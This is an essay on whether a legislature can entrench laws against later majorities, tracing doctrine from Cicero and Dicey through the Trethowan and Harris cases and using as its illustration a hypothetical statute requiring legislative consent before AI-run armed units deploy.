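# Whether a Legislature Can Legally Bind Itself Against Abolishing Its Own Powers

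## What it means for a legislature to bind itself

A legislature binds itself when it passes a law that later members cannot change in the ordinary way. It does this through entrenchment, the general name for any legal rule that makes a law harder to change or repeal than an ordinary law. Legislatures have tried to entrench churches, upper houses, voting rights and war memorials, and courts have disagreed on whether these attempts have any legal effect. The answer depends largely on where the legislature got its power.

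Suppose a country has a statute under which no armed unit run by artificial intelligence may deploy without a vote of the legislature. The statute creates a legislative veto over force, a rule that nobody may use or keep armed force without the legislature's consent. After an election, a new majority finds the votes slow and sometimes loses them, so its leaders introduce a one-line bill to repeal the statute. If the statute contains only the consent rule, an ordinary majority can repeal it. But suppose the drafters foresaw this and added a clause that allows repeal only by a two-thirds vote. The new majority, which holds 55 per cent of the seats, passes the bill anyway, and the defence ministry sends out the units. A member who voted against the bill goes to court, and the judges must decide whether the clause or the repeal prevails.

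### The rule against binding successors

The traditional answer, which is much older than parliaments, is that the repeal prevails. In 58 BC the tribune Publius Clodius drove the orator Cicero out of Rome with a law that included provisions meant to make its repeal impossible. In *Letters to Atticus, Book 3*, Cicero wrote from exile that nobody had ever honoured such provisions. Every law contains protections against repeal, he argued, and if they worked, Rome could hardly have repealed anything; but "when a law is repealed, so is the clause meant to prevent its repeal."

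Cicero worried more about how the clause would affect other people. Eight tribunes had drafted a bill to recall him, with a disclaimer that it would not enact anything existing laws made it unlawful to enact. Cicero thought the disclaimer needless and suspected malice. Clodius had already told a public meeting that the disclaimer marked the limit of what the next year's tribunes could do, and Cicero feared that timid tribunes might believe him. The clause did not keep Cicero out of Rome, since he was back within a year, but it led his own supporters to draft their bill as though it might.

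The English jurist Blackstone (1765), in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, quoted the Roman letter with approval and gave the rule its English form: "Acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." His example was a statute of Henry VII that protected anyone who had served the king actually on the throne from a later charge of treason. By its terms, the statute also protected them from attainder by Act of Parliament, in which Parliament itself condemned a person. Lawyers held that it barred ordinary prosecutions but could not stop a later Parliament from passing an attainder. Blackstone reasoned that a sovereign legislature acknowledges no superior on earth, and an earlier legislature that could bind the present one would be its superior.

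A. V. Dicey, the Oxford lawyer whose lectures became the standard account at the end of the nineteenth century, treated the rule as part of parliamentary sovereignty, the doctrine that a parliament can make or repeal any law and that no court can set its Acts aside. In Dicey's words, which Saunders and Dziedzic quote in *Parliamentary Sovereignty and Written Constitutions in Comparative Perspective*, Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever". It follows that no parliament can bind the next one, and that an Act about the constitution ranks no higher than any other Act. Dicey relied on political restraints to keep Parliament from abusing this power, namely public opinion, the threat of civil disobedience, and the fact that members represent the people they govern. The threat of disobedience, at least, seems weaker where the armed units contain no soldiers who could refuse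 an order.

Courts apply the rule by following the later of two conflicting statutes. Repeal is express when the later Act names the earlier one and ends it, and implied when the later Act merely contradicts it. In Blackstone's example of implied repeal, an old statute requires a juror to have an income of twenty pounds a year, and a new one sets the figure at twenty marks, a smaller sum, without mentioning the earlier statute. The new figure replaces the old one because they cannot both be the qualification. But where two statutes can operate together, both survive. If an old law lets the local quarter sessions try an offence and a new law lets the travelling assize judges try it, either court may do so.

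Implied repeal matters for the consent statute because the new majority could repeal it without saying so. A defence appropriation that lets the minister deploy "all available units" at his discretion could end the consent rule for AI-run units. A judge could also read the two laws together and conclude that a unit is not "available" until the legislature has voted. The result would depend on a few words in a long bill that most members may not have read.

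### Continuing and self-embracing sovereignty

Dicey's formula has an obvious difficulty. If a parliament can make any law, it should be able to make one that limits itself, but some laws would then be beyond its power. The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart addressed this in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by distinguishing two possible meanings of "sovereign".

A parliament with continuing sovereignty is free of legal limits at every moment of its existence. The only thing it cannot do is take power away from a future parliament, because each new parliament has all the power the last one had. A parliament with self-embracing sovereignty has power over its own powers, so it can impose a legal limit on itself. It can do this only once on a given subject, because the limit then holds.

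Neither version is logically preferable, since under each there is something that some parliament cannot do. Hart treats the choice between them as a question of fact about what a country's judges and officials accept as valid law, and he took the British rule of his day to be the continuing one. A statute cannot settle the question, because its authority to do so is what is in doubt. The British constitutional lawyers Ivor Jennings and William Wade had already taken opposite sides on whether Parliament could change how it makes law.

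In the example, judges who accept continuing sovereignty will say, as Cicero did of Clodius's clause, that the two-thirds clause fell with the rest of the statute. Judges who accept self-embracing sovereignty will say that the one-line bill never became law, because 55 per cent is less than two-thirds. They can also make a more modest argument, based on a 1931 remark by the Australian judge Owen Dixon that Saunders and Dziedzic cite. Dixon suggested that a British court might one day have to ask whether the supreme legislative power had "in truth been exercised in the manner required for its authentic expression". On this view the two-thirds clause changes what counts as an act of the legislature, much as a quorum rule does, without taking any subject away from it. Lawyers call such a clause a manner-and-form rule, meaning one that fixes how a law must be passed, for example by referendum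 or a two-thirds vote, but not what the law may say.

The modest version has difficulty with very high voting thresholds. A rule that requires a 95 per cent vote for repeal is formally a manner-and-form rule, but in practice it prohibits repeal, and it is hard to say at what percentage a voting requirement becomes a prohibition.

### Repeal, delegation and abolition

People say a legislature is "giving up its power" when it does any of three different things. It can repeal the consent statute, which removes one check but leaves its law-making power intact, so it can pass the statute again if it has the votes. It can delegate, which keeps the check but lets someone else exercise it, for instance by authorising the defence minister to approve deployments. The legislature can later take that authority back. Or it can abdicate, which gives up the power for good, as when it abolishes itself or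 hands its law-making to another body with no means of getting it back.

The classical doctrine allows a sovereign parliament to end its own existence. Dicey thought that a parliament could abdicate, and the blog Cake of Custom (2011) quotes his comparison, "If the Czar can abdicate, so can a Parliament." Blackstone, in a passage reprinted under the title *Of the Countries Subject to the Laws of England*, wrote that Parliament could remake the constitution of the kingdom "and of parliaments themselves", and he cited the Act of Union of 1707 and the statutes that set the interval between elections. The Union is the clearest case. The parliaments of England and Scotland agreed to articles under which a single parliament would represent the united kingdom, and neither met again in its old form. Yet if Dicey is right, a sovereign parliament cannot put even one statute about armed forces beyond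 the reach of a bare majority.

The Union was also meant to be permanent. Its articles united the kingdoms "for ever", and the Acts that protected the churches of England and Scotland were to stand as "fundamental and essential conditions of the union". The *Commentaries on the Laws of England* treat these words seriously, but Blackstone drew a political consequence from them, that a change to either church would "greatly endanger the union". The two parliaments that had made the bargain no longer existed to enforce it, and the new Parliament could break it.

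The difference between lending legislative power and giving it away was at issue in Manitoba during the First World War. The province's legislature passed an Initiative and Referendum Act in 1916. Eight per cent of the electors could petition for a bill, and if the Legislative Assembly did not pass it, the bill went to a popular vote. If a majority voted for it, it became law without the Assembly's approval and without royal assent, which the Lieutenant-Governor gives on behalf of the Crown. Voters could repeal existing laws the same way. The provincial government asked the courts whether the Act was valid. Chief Justice Mathers of the King's Bench thought it was, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the case went directly to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Canadian appeals.

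The province lost *Re the Initiative and Referendum Act* (1919) on a narrow ground. Canada's constitution let a province amend its own constitution except as regards the office of Lieutenant-Governor, and the Act cut the Lieutenant-Governor out of law-making. Viscount Haldane then raised a second difficulty and expressly left it undecided. An earlier case, *Hodge v. The Queen*, had allowed Ontario's legislature to entrust a board of commissioners with making rules about taverns. Haldane accepted that decision because the legislature had kept its own capacity, but he said it did not follow that a legislature could "create and endow with its own capacity a new legislative power". Later readers often cite these words as if they were the ruling, but they are a warning from a very senior court, which carries weight but does not bind.

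In the Manitoba Court of Appeal, Perdue had gone further and called the scheme an abdication. Even where the Assembly itself passed a bill that voters had petitioned for, it could not alter the bill's meaning, and so it would have bound itself. His colleague Cameron was unsure. He read the plain words of the province's amending power as letting the legislature transfer law-making to whomever it liked, so long as it did not alter the office of Lieutenant-Governor. None of this counts against a rule that the legislature must win a referendum before it repeals a certain law, because the legislature still makes the law under such a rule and the voters only consent, whereas the Manitoba scheme would have let voters legislate without the legislature.

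Haldane's test is whether the legislature keeps its capacity intact, so that it can revoke the powers it delegates and the recipient cannot change the terms. The test is sound as law, but the recipient can do a good deal to the legislature before the powers are revoked. During the Second World War the British Home Secretary detained a sitting member of the House of Commons, Captain Ramsay, under a regulation that rested on powers Parliament had delegated in 1939. Parliament could have withdrawn those powers at any time during the war. A legislature could likewise withdraw a minister's delegated authority over AI-run units, for as long as its members could meet and vote.

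### Who can set the limit, and how

The least disputed limits on a legislature come from an earlier constitution-maker. A legislature created by a constitution has only the powers the constitution gives it, on the conditions the constitution attaches. The British Parliament played this role for its colonies. In the Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865 it gave colonial legislatures full power over their own constitutions and procedure, provided that they passed such laws in the "manner and form" that the law in force required, which is where the phrase comes from. A century later, in *Ranasinghe*, a case from Ceylon, the Privy Council held that a legislature has "no power to ignore the conditions of law-making" in the instrument that regulates it. According to Saunders and Dziedzic, the court added that this is so whether or not the legislature is sovereign. In countries with written constitutions,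 the usual theory traces the limits to constituent power, the power to make a new constitution, which lawyers generally ascribe to the people. The amending power comes from the constitution itself and is only a power to change it.

A legislature acting alone has more difficulty limiting itself through an ordinary statute, even where nobody claims that it is sovereign. When South Carolina's General Assembly took the Confederate flag off the state capitol in 2000, the compromise law also barred the removal of many monuments and the renaming of public places, and it required a two-thirds vote in each house to amend or repeal the law. Sanders (2021), in *State Con Law Case of the Week*, reports that in *Pinckney v. Peeler* the state's Supreme Court upheld the restrictions on monuments but struck down the two-thirds clause, because "the General Assembly shall legislate by majority vote" unless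 the constitution provides otherwise. The judges relied on a 1905 United States Supreme Court decision about a dam across a creek, which held that a state legislature was free to disregard a petition requirement in one of its own general laws. Sanders doubts the South Carolina court's premise that the Assembly's power is "plenary", since the people may have delegated only reasonable power, but he accepts the result.

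The country in the example would therefore lose its two-thirds clause under either theory. If its legislature is sovereign in the continuing sense, nothing can bind it. If a written constitution governs the legislature and provides for majority voting, a statute cannot change that. The clause would survive only if it were in the constitution or if a court accepted self-embracing sovereignty.

Courts can also create limits, although in most cases judges only enforce limits that others wrote. Indian judges have gone further with the basic structure doctrine, under which the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy its essential features, even where the text sets no such limit.

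Those who want to protect a law against later majorities have used five main devices:

- Special wording: the law stays in force against later statutes unless they use a prescribed phrase. The American Religious Freedom Restoration Act yields only to laws that "explicitly exclude" it, and Sanders notes an argument that even this may be unconstitutional.
- Special majority: repeal needs more than half the votes, commonly two-thirds.
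- Referendum: repeal needs the approval of the voters, and drafters usually add double entrenchment, which protects the protecting clause as well, so that an ordinary vote cannot remove it first.
- Eternity clause: the constitution declares that nobody may ever amend certain principles.
- Expiry rule: an authority lapses on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it.

The expiry rule differs from the other devices in what happens when the legislature does nothing. A consent statute with a two-thirds clause stays in force until someone challenges it, and the outcome then depends on whether the clause is valid. An authority to keep AI-run units that expires every year continues only if a majority votes to renew it. No court has to accept a theory of sovereignty for this to work. But an ordinary majority can also vote once to make the authority permanent, and if nothing protects the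 expiry date itself, that vote is as valid as any other.

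## New South Wales, 1929–1932: an upper house protected by referendum

In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales, an Australian state, tried to prevent an ordinary parliamentary majority from abolishing or altering its upper house, the Legislative Council. The government of the day appointed the Council's members, while voters elected the lower house, the Legislative Assembly. The Labor Party wanted to abolish the Council, so the majority of 1929, which wanted to keep it, added section 7A to the state's Constitution Act 1902. The section required a majority of those voting at a referendum to approve any bill to abolish the Council, or to alter its constitution or powers, before the bill could be presented for royal assent. The referendum could take place no sooner than two months after both chambers had passed the bill. Subsection 6 applied the same procedure to any bill to repeal or amend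 section 7A itself.

Labor won the next election under Jack Lang, and in December 1930 both chambers passed two bills. One was to repeal section 7A. The other was to abolish the Council, vacate its members' seats and replace references to Parliament in other laws with references to the King and the Assembly. The government submitted neither bill to the voters.

The Council itself had introduced both bills. Justice Rich explained why in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931), the High Court of Australia's decision on the dispute. The government had announced that it would take measures to get such bills through both chambers, and the obvious measure in an appointed chamber was to appoint more members. The Council apparently believed that nobody could lawfully assent to the bills without a referendum, so it passed them and relied entirely on section 7A instead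 of voting them down.

### From the injunction to the Privy Council

Two members of the Council, whom the plaintiffs' law firm Allens names as Trethowan and Playfair, sued the ministers and the Council's President, Sir John Peden, who was responsible for presenting the Council's bills to the Governor. The ministers refused to promise to hold the bills back, so on 11 December Justice Long Innes granted a temporary injunction. Before Christmas the state's Full Court made it permanent by four votes to one, as the United Press Association reported in *Upper House to Stay*. Long Innes dissented because he thought the parliament of 1929 had no right to restrict the power of repeal.

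Courts usually review a law after it has come into force, but here they stopped two bills from being presented to the Governor for assent. The High Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, but not on whether the injunction was proper. It considered only whether the state parliament could abolish the Council, alter its constitution or powers, or repeal section 7A except in the way section 7A prescribed.

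The answer depended on the wording of section 5 of the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. It gave every representative legislature full power to legislate on its own "constitution, powers, and procedure", with the proviso that such laws had to be "passed in such manner and form" as the law then in force in the colony required, including the colony's own statutes.

The ministers' counsel accepted that section 7A would have been valid if it had stopped at subsection 5, because Parliament could then have repealed it whenever it liked. The plaintiffs' counsel accepted that a law declaring itself unrepealable would not stop anyone from repealing it. The two sides disputed only the clause that allowed repeal with the voters' consent and not without it.

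Three judges, Rich, Starke and Dixon, held that the clause was binding. Dixon, whose reasoning is the most careful, thought that the first part of section 5, read alone, would defeat any attempt at self-limitation, since a legislature that always has full power over its own powers can always take back what it has given up. But the proviso subjects the exercise of that power to local laws already in force. Section 7A was such a law when the repeal bill came before the chambers, so the bill had to comply with it. Dixon added that a local law could prescribe only how later laws on these subjects must be made.

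Rich also reached the same result by reasoning that Parliament could alter its own composition and had added the electorate to the legislature for this class of bill, much as it might have added a third chamber. Starke argued that the greater a legislature's power over its own constitution, the clearer its authority to make that constitution rigid.

Chief Justice Gavan Duffy dissented on the ground that whoever imposes a condition can remove it. He also read "passed" in the proviso as covering only what the legislature or one of its branches does, so a referendum could not be part of the manner in which a law is passed. Rich and Dixon replied that when the British Parliament wrote the proviso, it was concerned with rules that required a governor to reserve certain bills for the monarch or to have copies laid before the Houses in London, and those steps took place outside the colonial chambers.

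The other dissenter, McTiernan, compared Parliament to a person making a will. If a law forbade a testator to change his will until a majority of his next of kin had approved the change by secret ballot, this could be described as a new manner of altering wills, but the testator would have lost the power to alter his own. This is a serious objection to any theory that relies on the label "manner and form", and it would be decisive if Parliament had made repeal depend on the consent of, say, a bishop or a trade association. It has less force against a referendum, because the electors are the people on whose behalf a parliament legislates, whereas next of kin have interests opposed to the testator's.

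The government appealed again, to the Privy Council in London, and lost on 31 May 1932. *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) treats section 5 as the "master section" and reads its two parts together, so the legislature held its power subject to the proviso. Presenting the repeal bill without a referendum would have been unlawful, and the bill would not have become a valid law even if it had received the royal assent. The constitutional lawyer Ian Loveland has called the judgment superficial, since most of it recites the background and only three pages give reasons. The judges declined to discuss counsel's many hypothetical cases, and so left open how far the principle extends, including whether it could ever bind the parliament at Westminster.

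Lang had lost office about two weeks before the ruling, when the Governor dismissed him over a separate dispute. In 1933 voters approved a reconstituted Council, and in 1961 they rejected another Labor government's proposal to abolish it. The Council still sits. Section 7A therefore did what its drafters intended, but only because a court was willing to act within days and ministers were willing to obey.

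### McCawley and the constitution without a lock

Lang's lawyers believed that a recent Privy Council decision, *McCawley v The King* (1920), supported them. Queensland's Constitution Act of 1867 let judges hold office during good behaviour. In 1916 the Queensland parliament passed an ordinary statute that allowed the government to appoint a judge of the Court of Industrial Arbitration for seven years. Opponents argued that the later Act was invalid because it conflicted with the constitution, and the High Court agreed by four votes to three.

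In *McCawley v The King*, the Privy Council reversed that decision. Lord Birkenhead distinguished between "controlled" constitutions, which a legislature can change only by a special procedure, and "uncontrolled" ones, which it can change like any other law. He explained that a written constitution may be uncontrolled. Queensland's was, so the Act of 1916 prevailed, and Parliament did not have to announce that it was amending the constitution.

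The two decisions are consistent. Birkenhead had said that in a controlled constitution one could point to specific articles that prescribe "with meticulous precision" how to alter it. The Queensland provisions on judges prescribed no such procedure, but section 7A did. Under *McCawley*, a statute that prescribes no special procedure for its own amendment is open to implied repeal, even if it is called the Constitution Act. *Trethowan* applies to a statute that does prescribe one, at least where a higher law such as the Act of 1865 makes the procedure binding.

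### Why a single lock fails

Section 7A is a case of double entrenchment, and a small example shows why the protecting clause needs protection too. Take a legislature of 100 members and a statute with two sections:

1. No armed unit run by artificial intelligence may deploy without a vote of the legislature.
2. No bill to repeal or amend section 1 is valid unless two-thirds of the members vote for it.

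A government with 55 votes wants to end the veto. Repealing section 1 takes 67 votes, so the government first introduces a bill to repeal section 2. That bill leaves section 1 alone, so no special rule applies and 55 votes are enough. The next day, with section 2 gone, the government introduces a second bill to repeal section 1, and 55 votes are enough for that too. It probably needs two bills because section 2 would still be in force while a combined bill was going through.

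If section 2 also says "This section also applies to a bill to repeal or amend this section," the first bill needs 67 votes as well, and the route is closed. The statute does not need a third section to protect the second, a fourth to protect the third, and so on, because section 2 covers itself.

Legislatures have repealed special-majority requirements by simple majority when the requirements themselves were unprotected. New South Wales's first constitution, of 1855, required special majorities for bills that altered the Legislative Council, but no special majority protected that requirement, and the legislature repealed it in 1857. As McTiernan pointed out in his dissent, the British minister who sent the constitution out had told the Governor that the new legislature could remove the conditions by simple majorities. Queensland's parliament did the same in 1908 to a two-thirds rule for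 changes to its own upper house. Starke quoted the constitutional scholar Berriedale Keith, who observed that Queensland's two-thirds requirement did not cover the proviso that contained it, and that the really effective method was to extend the requirement to any change in the rule itself.

If a drafter forgets to make a protecting clause cover itself, a court might infer that it does, on the ground that the clause is of little use otherwise. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, the philosopher Peter Suber discusses whether such a clause in the United States Constitution could be repealed. Article V provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but no clause protects that provision. The states might therefore be able to repeal it by the usual procedure and then take away a state's equal vote. Suber finds good policy arguments on both sides. For his analysis,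 he assumes that a protecting clause that does not mention itself is open to ordinary repeal, and drafters would be safer assuming the same.

### Can a rule of change change itself?

Double entrenchment depends on a rule that applies to itself, and the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that a rule could do this. His puzzle concerns the highest clause in a legal system, which sets out how to amend the constitution. Suppose this clause requires a two-thirds majority, and two-thirds of the members vote to amend it so that a simple majority will be enough in future. The new clause is valid only because its makers followed the old one, yet it contradicts the old one by letting a simple majority amend the constitution. Ross held that a conclusion cannot validly contradict the premise from which it follows. A still higher rule for changing the amending clause would avoid the contradiction,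 but that rule would need another rule for changing it, and so on without end.

If Ross is right, an amending clause cannot be used to amend itself. In Hart's terms, an all-powerful amending clause must have continuing power and can never have self-embracing power, whatever the country's courts have decided. A provision such as subsection 6 would also be suspect, because it governs its own repeal.

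In New South Wales the difficulty had a practical answer, because section 7A drew its authority from section 5 of the British Act of 1865, which gave force to whatever local procedure was in place. Dixon touched on the logical question and saw "no logical reason" why a power over one's own powers should not include the capacity to reduce that very power. He thought that whether a given legislature had this capacity depended on the words of the statute that created it. Ross's puzzle is therefore hardest where the amending clause is the highest rule in the legal system.

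Suber replies that legal rules are valid or invalid for legal reasons. Forty-seven American states have amended the clauses that govern amendment, and as far as he knows no court has struck down such an amendment because of the logic of self-application. Ross must say either that the courts have been wrong, which is a criticism and not a statement of the law, or that what the courts uphold as law is not law, which Suber finds preposterous.

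Suber is more convincing than Ross on whether self-amendment is lawful. A contradiction between an old rule and a new one is also less troubling than Ross supposed, because the two apply at different times. But Suber admits that the American history does not show whether an amending clause can bind itself permanently, which is the most important question for entrenchment. His own best example also shows an awkward consequence of his appeal to what courts and officials accept.

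Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* describes a dispute over the amendment article of New Mexico's constitution, whose fifth section allows changes to the first section only through a constitutional convention. In 1964 the voters approved an amendment to a different article, which limited the subjects the legislature could consider in even-numbered years. The state's attorney general ruled that this had also changed the first section, although no convention had been called, because legislators could no longer propose constitutional amendments in those years. His successor disagreed that the first section had changed, but ruled in 1970 that an ordinary amendment could repeal the fifth section, which did not protect itself. The voters rejected repeal several times. Also in 1970, the legislature proposed eight constitutional amendments,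 although both attorneys general had read the constitution as forbidding such proposals in even-numbered years. If acceptance can make a self-applying rule valid, it can also excuse a breach of one, and the attorney general doubted that a court would annul the amendments if the voters approved them.

### Queensland abolishes its upper house

Queensland's upper house had no entrenched protection once the two-thirds rule was gone. The state's parliament then passed an Act in 1908 for settling deadlocks. If the Legislative Council rejected a bill in two successive sessions, the government could put it to a referendum, and if voters approved, the bill could become law without the Council. In 1917 the High Court upheld this scheme in *Taylor v The Attorney-General of Queensland* and accepted that the state's legislature could abolish the Council. The government held a referendum on abolition that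 year, and voters rejected it.

The referendum under the Act of 1908 let a government bypass the Council. It did not protect the Council, because a government did not have to hold one when both chambers agreed. Queensland's councillors, like those of New South Wales, were appointed, and the Labor government appointed enough supporters to obtain a majority. In October 1921 the Council voted for its own abolition, which took effect in March 1922, less than five years after voters had rejected it. A clause like section 7A, if in force, would have required another referendum on the bill.

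In 1934 Queensland did adopt such a clause, but it required a referendum before Parliament could restore an upper house. Because these clauses protect whatever arrangement exists when a majority enacts them, the same device has preserved the Council in New South Wales and prevented its return in Queensland, which remains the only Australian state with a single chamber.

### The present rule, and a veto over deployment

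The Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865 no longer governs new state laws. Section 6 of the Australia Act 1986 has replaced it in this area. Under section 6, a state law respecting the "constitution, powers or procedure" of the state's parliament has no effect unless the parliament makes it in the manner and form that an earlier law of that parliament requires. Section 6 uses "made" where the 1865 Act used "passed", which removes the textual basis for Gavan Duffy's narrow reading.

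The High Court applied section 6 in *Attorney-General for the State of Western Australia v Marquet* (2003). In December 2001 the government of Western Australia tried to change the distribution of parliamentary seats. A 1947 statute required any bill to "amend" it to pass by an absolute majority in each chamber, meaning more than half of all members, not just of those voting. The government used two bills, one to repeal the 1947 statute and one to put new electoral rules elsewhere. Neither won an absolute majority in the state's Legislative Council, and Laurence Marquet, the official who would have presented them to the Governor, went to court to find out whether he could.

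According to the High Court's catchwords, much of the dispute was about whether a rule on amending the Act also covered a bill to repeal it. The majority held that it did, at least where the government was replacing the old scheme with a new one. This is sensible, because a legislature could otherwise escape the rule by making a larger change. The court also held that the bills concerned the "constitution" of the state parliament, because electoral law determines how its members are chosen. Justice Kirby dissented. The government eventually secured an absolute majority, and the reform passed in 2005.

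Under section 6, a lock on a veto over deployment holds only if the bill that repeals the veto is itself a law about the constitution, powers or procedure of Parliament. The section binds only state parliaments, and Australia's armed forces are federal, so it applies to military deployment only by analogy. A state could face the question directly over armed police units run by AI.

There is a strong case that section 5 does not protect a rule requiring the legislature's consent to a deployment. Such a rule limits what a minister or commander may do, so it is a law about the executive. Dixon said the power in section 5 "does not extend to the executive power in the constitution", and he explained a legislature's "powers" as its own legislative authority. Members who approve a deployment by resolution are not making law. On this reading, a bare majority could repeal the veto, however elaborate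 the procedure meant to protect it.

On the other hand, a parliament whose consent is required for the use of force has a power in the ordinary sense, and loses it when that requirement is repealed. The plaintiffs' counsel in *Trethowan* argued more broadly that a clause restricting repeal is by its nature a law about Parliament's power to repeal. If that were enough, any statute could qualify for protection by including such a clause, and the three subjects named in section 6 would limit nothing. In *Marquet* the court considered whether electoral boundaries concerned the constitution of Parliament, which suggests that the subject of the bill matters.

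Better drafting could narrow the gap. Loveland (2022), in *The Right Honourable Boris Johnson MP v The Prime Minister*, invents a British statute meant to keep the United Kingdom out of the European Union, and a judgment on that statute. The first section bars the Crown from ratifying a treaty of accession. The second forbids Parliament to pass laws that remove that treaty power or transfer it to anyone else. Each section has its own clause requiring 400 votes in the House of Commons and a referendum with a 75 per cent turnout and a 55 per cent majority for repeal.

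A consent statute could copy the division, with one section forbidding deployment without a vote and another forbidding Parliament to make any law authorising deployment without one. The second section limits the subjects of legislation, which is much closer to what Dixon meant by a law on a legislature's powers. A hostile majority would then repeal only the first section and argue that its bill concerned the executive alone. To stop it, a court would have to find that the bill also contradicted the second section, and so altered Parliament's powers without expressly mentioning them. *McCawley* supports that reasoning, since it confirms that an inconsistent statute can amend a constitution without expressly doing so, but no Australian court has had to decide the point.

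## South Africa, 1951–1957: a two-thirds rule defeated by enlarging the Senate

The Union of South Africa began in 1910 with a rule on voting rights that an ordinary majority of its parliament could not change. Four British territories formed the Union under the South Africa Act 1909, which the British Parliament passed from a draft by the territories' delegates. In the Cape, men of any race could vote if they met a property or income test, while the Transvaal and the Orange Free State allowed only white men to vote. According to *Der Verfassungsstreit in der Südafrikanischen Union um das Wahlgesetz von 1951* (1953), a German legal report on the later dispute, the delegates could agree on union only by adding special guarantees, known as the entrenched clauses.

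Section 35 let Parliament set voting qualifications, but the two houses had to sit together to pass any law disqualifying a Cape voter "by reason of his race or colour only", and two-thirds of their total membership had to agree to it at the third reading. Section 137 gave the country's two official languages equal status. Section 152 let Parliament change the rest of the Act by ordinary law, but required the same two-thirds vote for any change to section 35, section 137 or section 152 itself, a double entrenchment like that in New South Wales.

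Parliament could still weaken the Cape's non-white vote without breaking the two-thirds rule. In 1930 and 1931 it gave the vote to white women and to all white men over 21, and kept the old tests for everyone else. Section 35 did not apply because this disqualified nobody, but it reduced the weight of each non-white vote. In 1936 a joint sitting reached a two-thirds majority and moved the Cape's black voters to a separate roll. The common roll still included Asian voters and voters of mixed ancestry, whom South African law classed as "Coloured".

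### The Act of 1951 and the Harris judgment

The National Party won the 1948 election on a programme of apartheid. In the Cape it took 26 seats against 27 for the United Party, which owed 12 of its seats to Coloured votes. In March 1951 D. F. Malan's government introduced a bill to move the Cape's Coloured voters to a separate roll, where they would elect four white members. The government did not have the 138 votes needed for a two-thirds majority in a joint sitting of all 207 members, so it put the bill through each house separately. The bill passed by 74 votes to 64 in the House of Assembly and 21 to 16 in the Senate, a total of 95 votes in favour.

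The government's legal case depended on the Statute of Westminster 1931, in which the British Parliament freed the self-governing dominions from the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. The 1865 Act had made the referendum requirement binding in New South Wales. The government argued that only that Act had made section 152 binding, and that without it the Union parliament was as sovereign as the British one. Many constitutional scholars agreed. The Appellate Division, the country's highest court, had apparently taken the same view in *Ndlwana v Hofmeyr* (1937), saying that Parliament "can adopt any procedure it thinks fit".

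Both houses had approved the Statute of Westminster by resolution, on the express understanding that it would not derogate from the entrenched clauses. When the opposition leader, J. G. N. Strauss, objected to the bill, the Speaker answered that a later resolution could undo this one, like any other. He was right, since a promise by one parliament does not bind the next, but his answer did not settle whether the entrenched clauses were binding without the promise.

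Four Coloured voters sued. The Cape court doubted the 1937 decision but felt bound by it, and dismissed the case. On 20 March 1952 the Appellate Division reversed the dismissal in *Harris v Minister of the Interior* and held that the Act was void. liberalism.co.za's *Constitutional Crisis (1951-1955)* lists the five judges, who were unanimous: Chief Justice Centlivres and Justices Greenberg, Schreiner, Van den Heever and Hoexter.

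Centlivres began with the Act of 1865. It stopped colonial parliaments from contradicting British statutes, but section 152 of the South Africa Act was a British provision that gave the Union parliament power to amend its constitution. Parliament had therefore held the full amending power since 1910, on condition that it used a joint sitting for certain subjects. Because that condition came from the South Africa Act, it remained in force when the Act of 1865 ceased to apply.

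The government also argued that the Statute of Westminster let "the Parliament of a Dominion" repeal British statutes, including the South Africa Act. Centlivres replied that the South Africa Act itself defines the Parliament of the Union. For most purposes Parliament consists of the King and two houses that vote separately, but for the entrenched clauses it consists of the King and the two houses sitting together, with two-thirds of all members in favour. In 1951 the houses had voted separately, so for this purpose they had not acted as Parliament.

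The court could therefore hold that Parliament was sovereign and still strike down its Act. Parliament could legislate on any subject, and no foreign legislature had authority over it. Centlivres called it a "manifest absurdity" to deny the Union's sovereignty merely because the two houses sitting separately could not amend certain sections. He added that nobody doubts the United States is a sovereign state, although Congress cannot pass whatever law it likes.

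The court also had to dispose of *Ndlwana*. It observed that even in Britain judges would not enforce a document whose opening words showed that the Lords, the Commons or the monarch had not consented. A British government without a Commons majority also could not pass a law by calling a joint sitting with the Lords and winning the vote there. People need a rule for identifying an act of Parliament before they can obey it, and in South Africa section 152 was part of that rule.

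Britain had written clauses into the Statute of Westminster to preserve the constitutions of Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not South Africa's. This weakens the court's reasoning because it suggests that Britain meant to leave the Union parliament free. The court thought the clauses had been added out of caution and noted that an official conference report of 1929 had described the Union's amending power as subject to section 152. I find the court's answer persuasive, but a judge could reasonably have gone the other way.

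*Harris* leaves open whether a legislature can bind itself, because the South African limit came from the instrument that created the parliament. The court therefore did not have to choose between Hart's continuing and self-embracing sovereignty.

### A parliament that sat as a court

Malan rejected the judgment the same day, objecting that appointed judges had denied the sovereignty of elected representatives. A month later his government introduced the High Court of Parliament Bill, which passed by ordinary majorities. It made the members of both houses a court that could review any Appellate Division decision since December 1931 that had held an Act of Parliament invalid. Only a minister could apply to it, fifty members made a quorum, and a simple majority decided. A committee of ten members would first hear the case and recommend a decision.

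The opposition boycotted the new court. On 27 August 1952 the court's members, all from the governing party, reversed *Harris* and declared the Act of 1951 valid. Two days later the Cape court held that the High Court of Parliament Act was invalid, and on 13 November the Appellate Division unanimously agreed.

The government argued that the entrenched clauses protected voting rights but not the organisation of the courts, which Parliament could change by ordinary law. The judges accepted that Parliament had wide power over the courts, but not that it could use this power to leave the voters without a remedy. Under section 152, a law passed in the wrong way was invalid, and only a court of law could apply that sanction. *Der Verfassungsstreit in der Südafrikanischen Union um das Wahlgesetz von 1951* sets out why the judges thought the new High Court of Parliament was not a court of law. Its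 members were judging their own legislation, most had no judicial qualifications, and the voters could not apply to it. Centlivres wrote that the Act "must be judged by its substance and not by the nomenclature it uses", and in substance the new court was Parliament voting by a bare majority.

Van den Heever reasoned more broadly that Parliament in its ordinary form had no power over the Cape franchise and "cannot empower another to do what it cannot do itself." He also described the clause as a restraint on power rather than a regulation of method, which is a stricter view than the reasoning in *Harris*.

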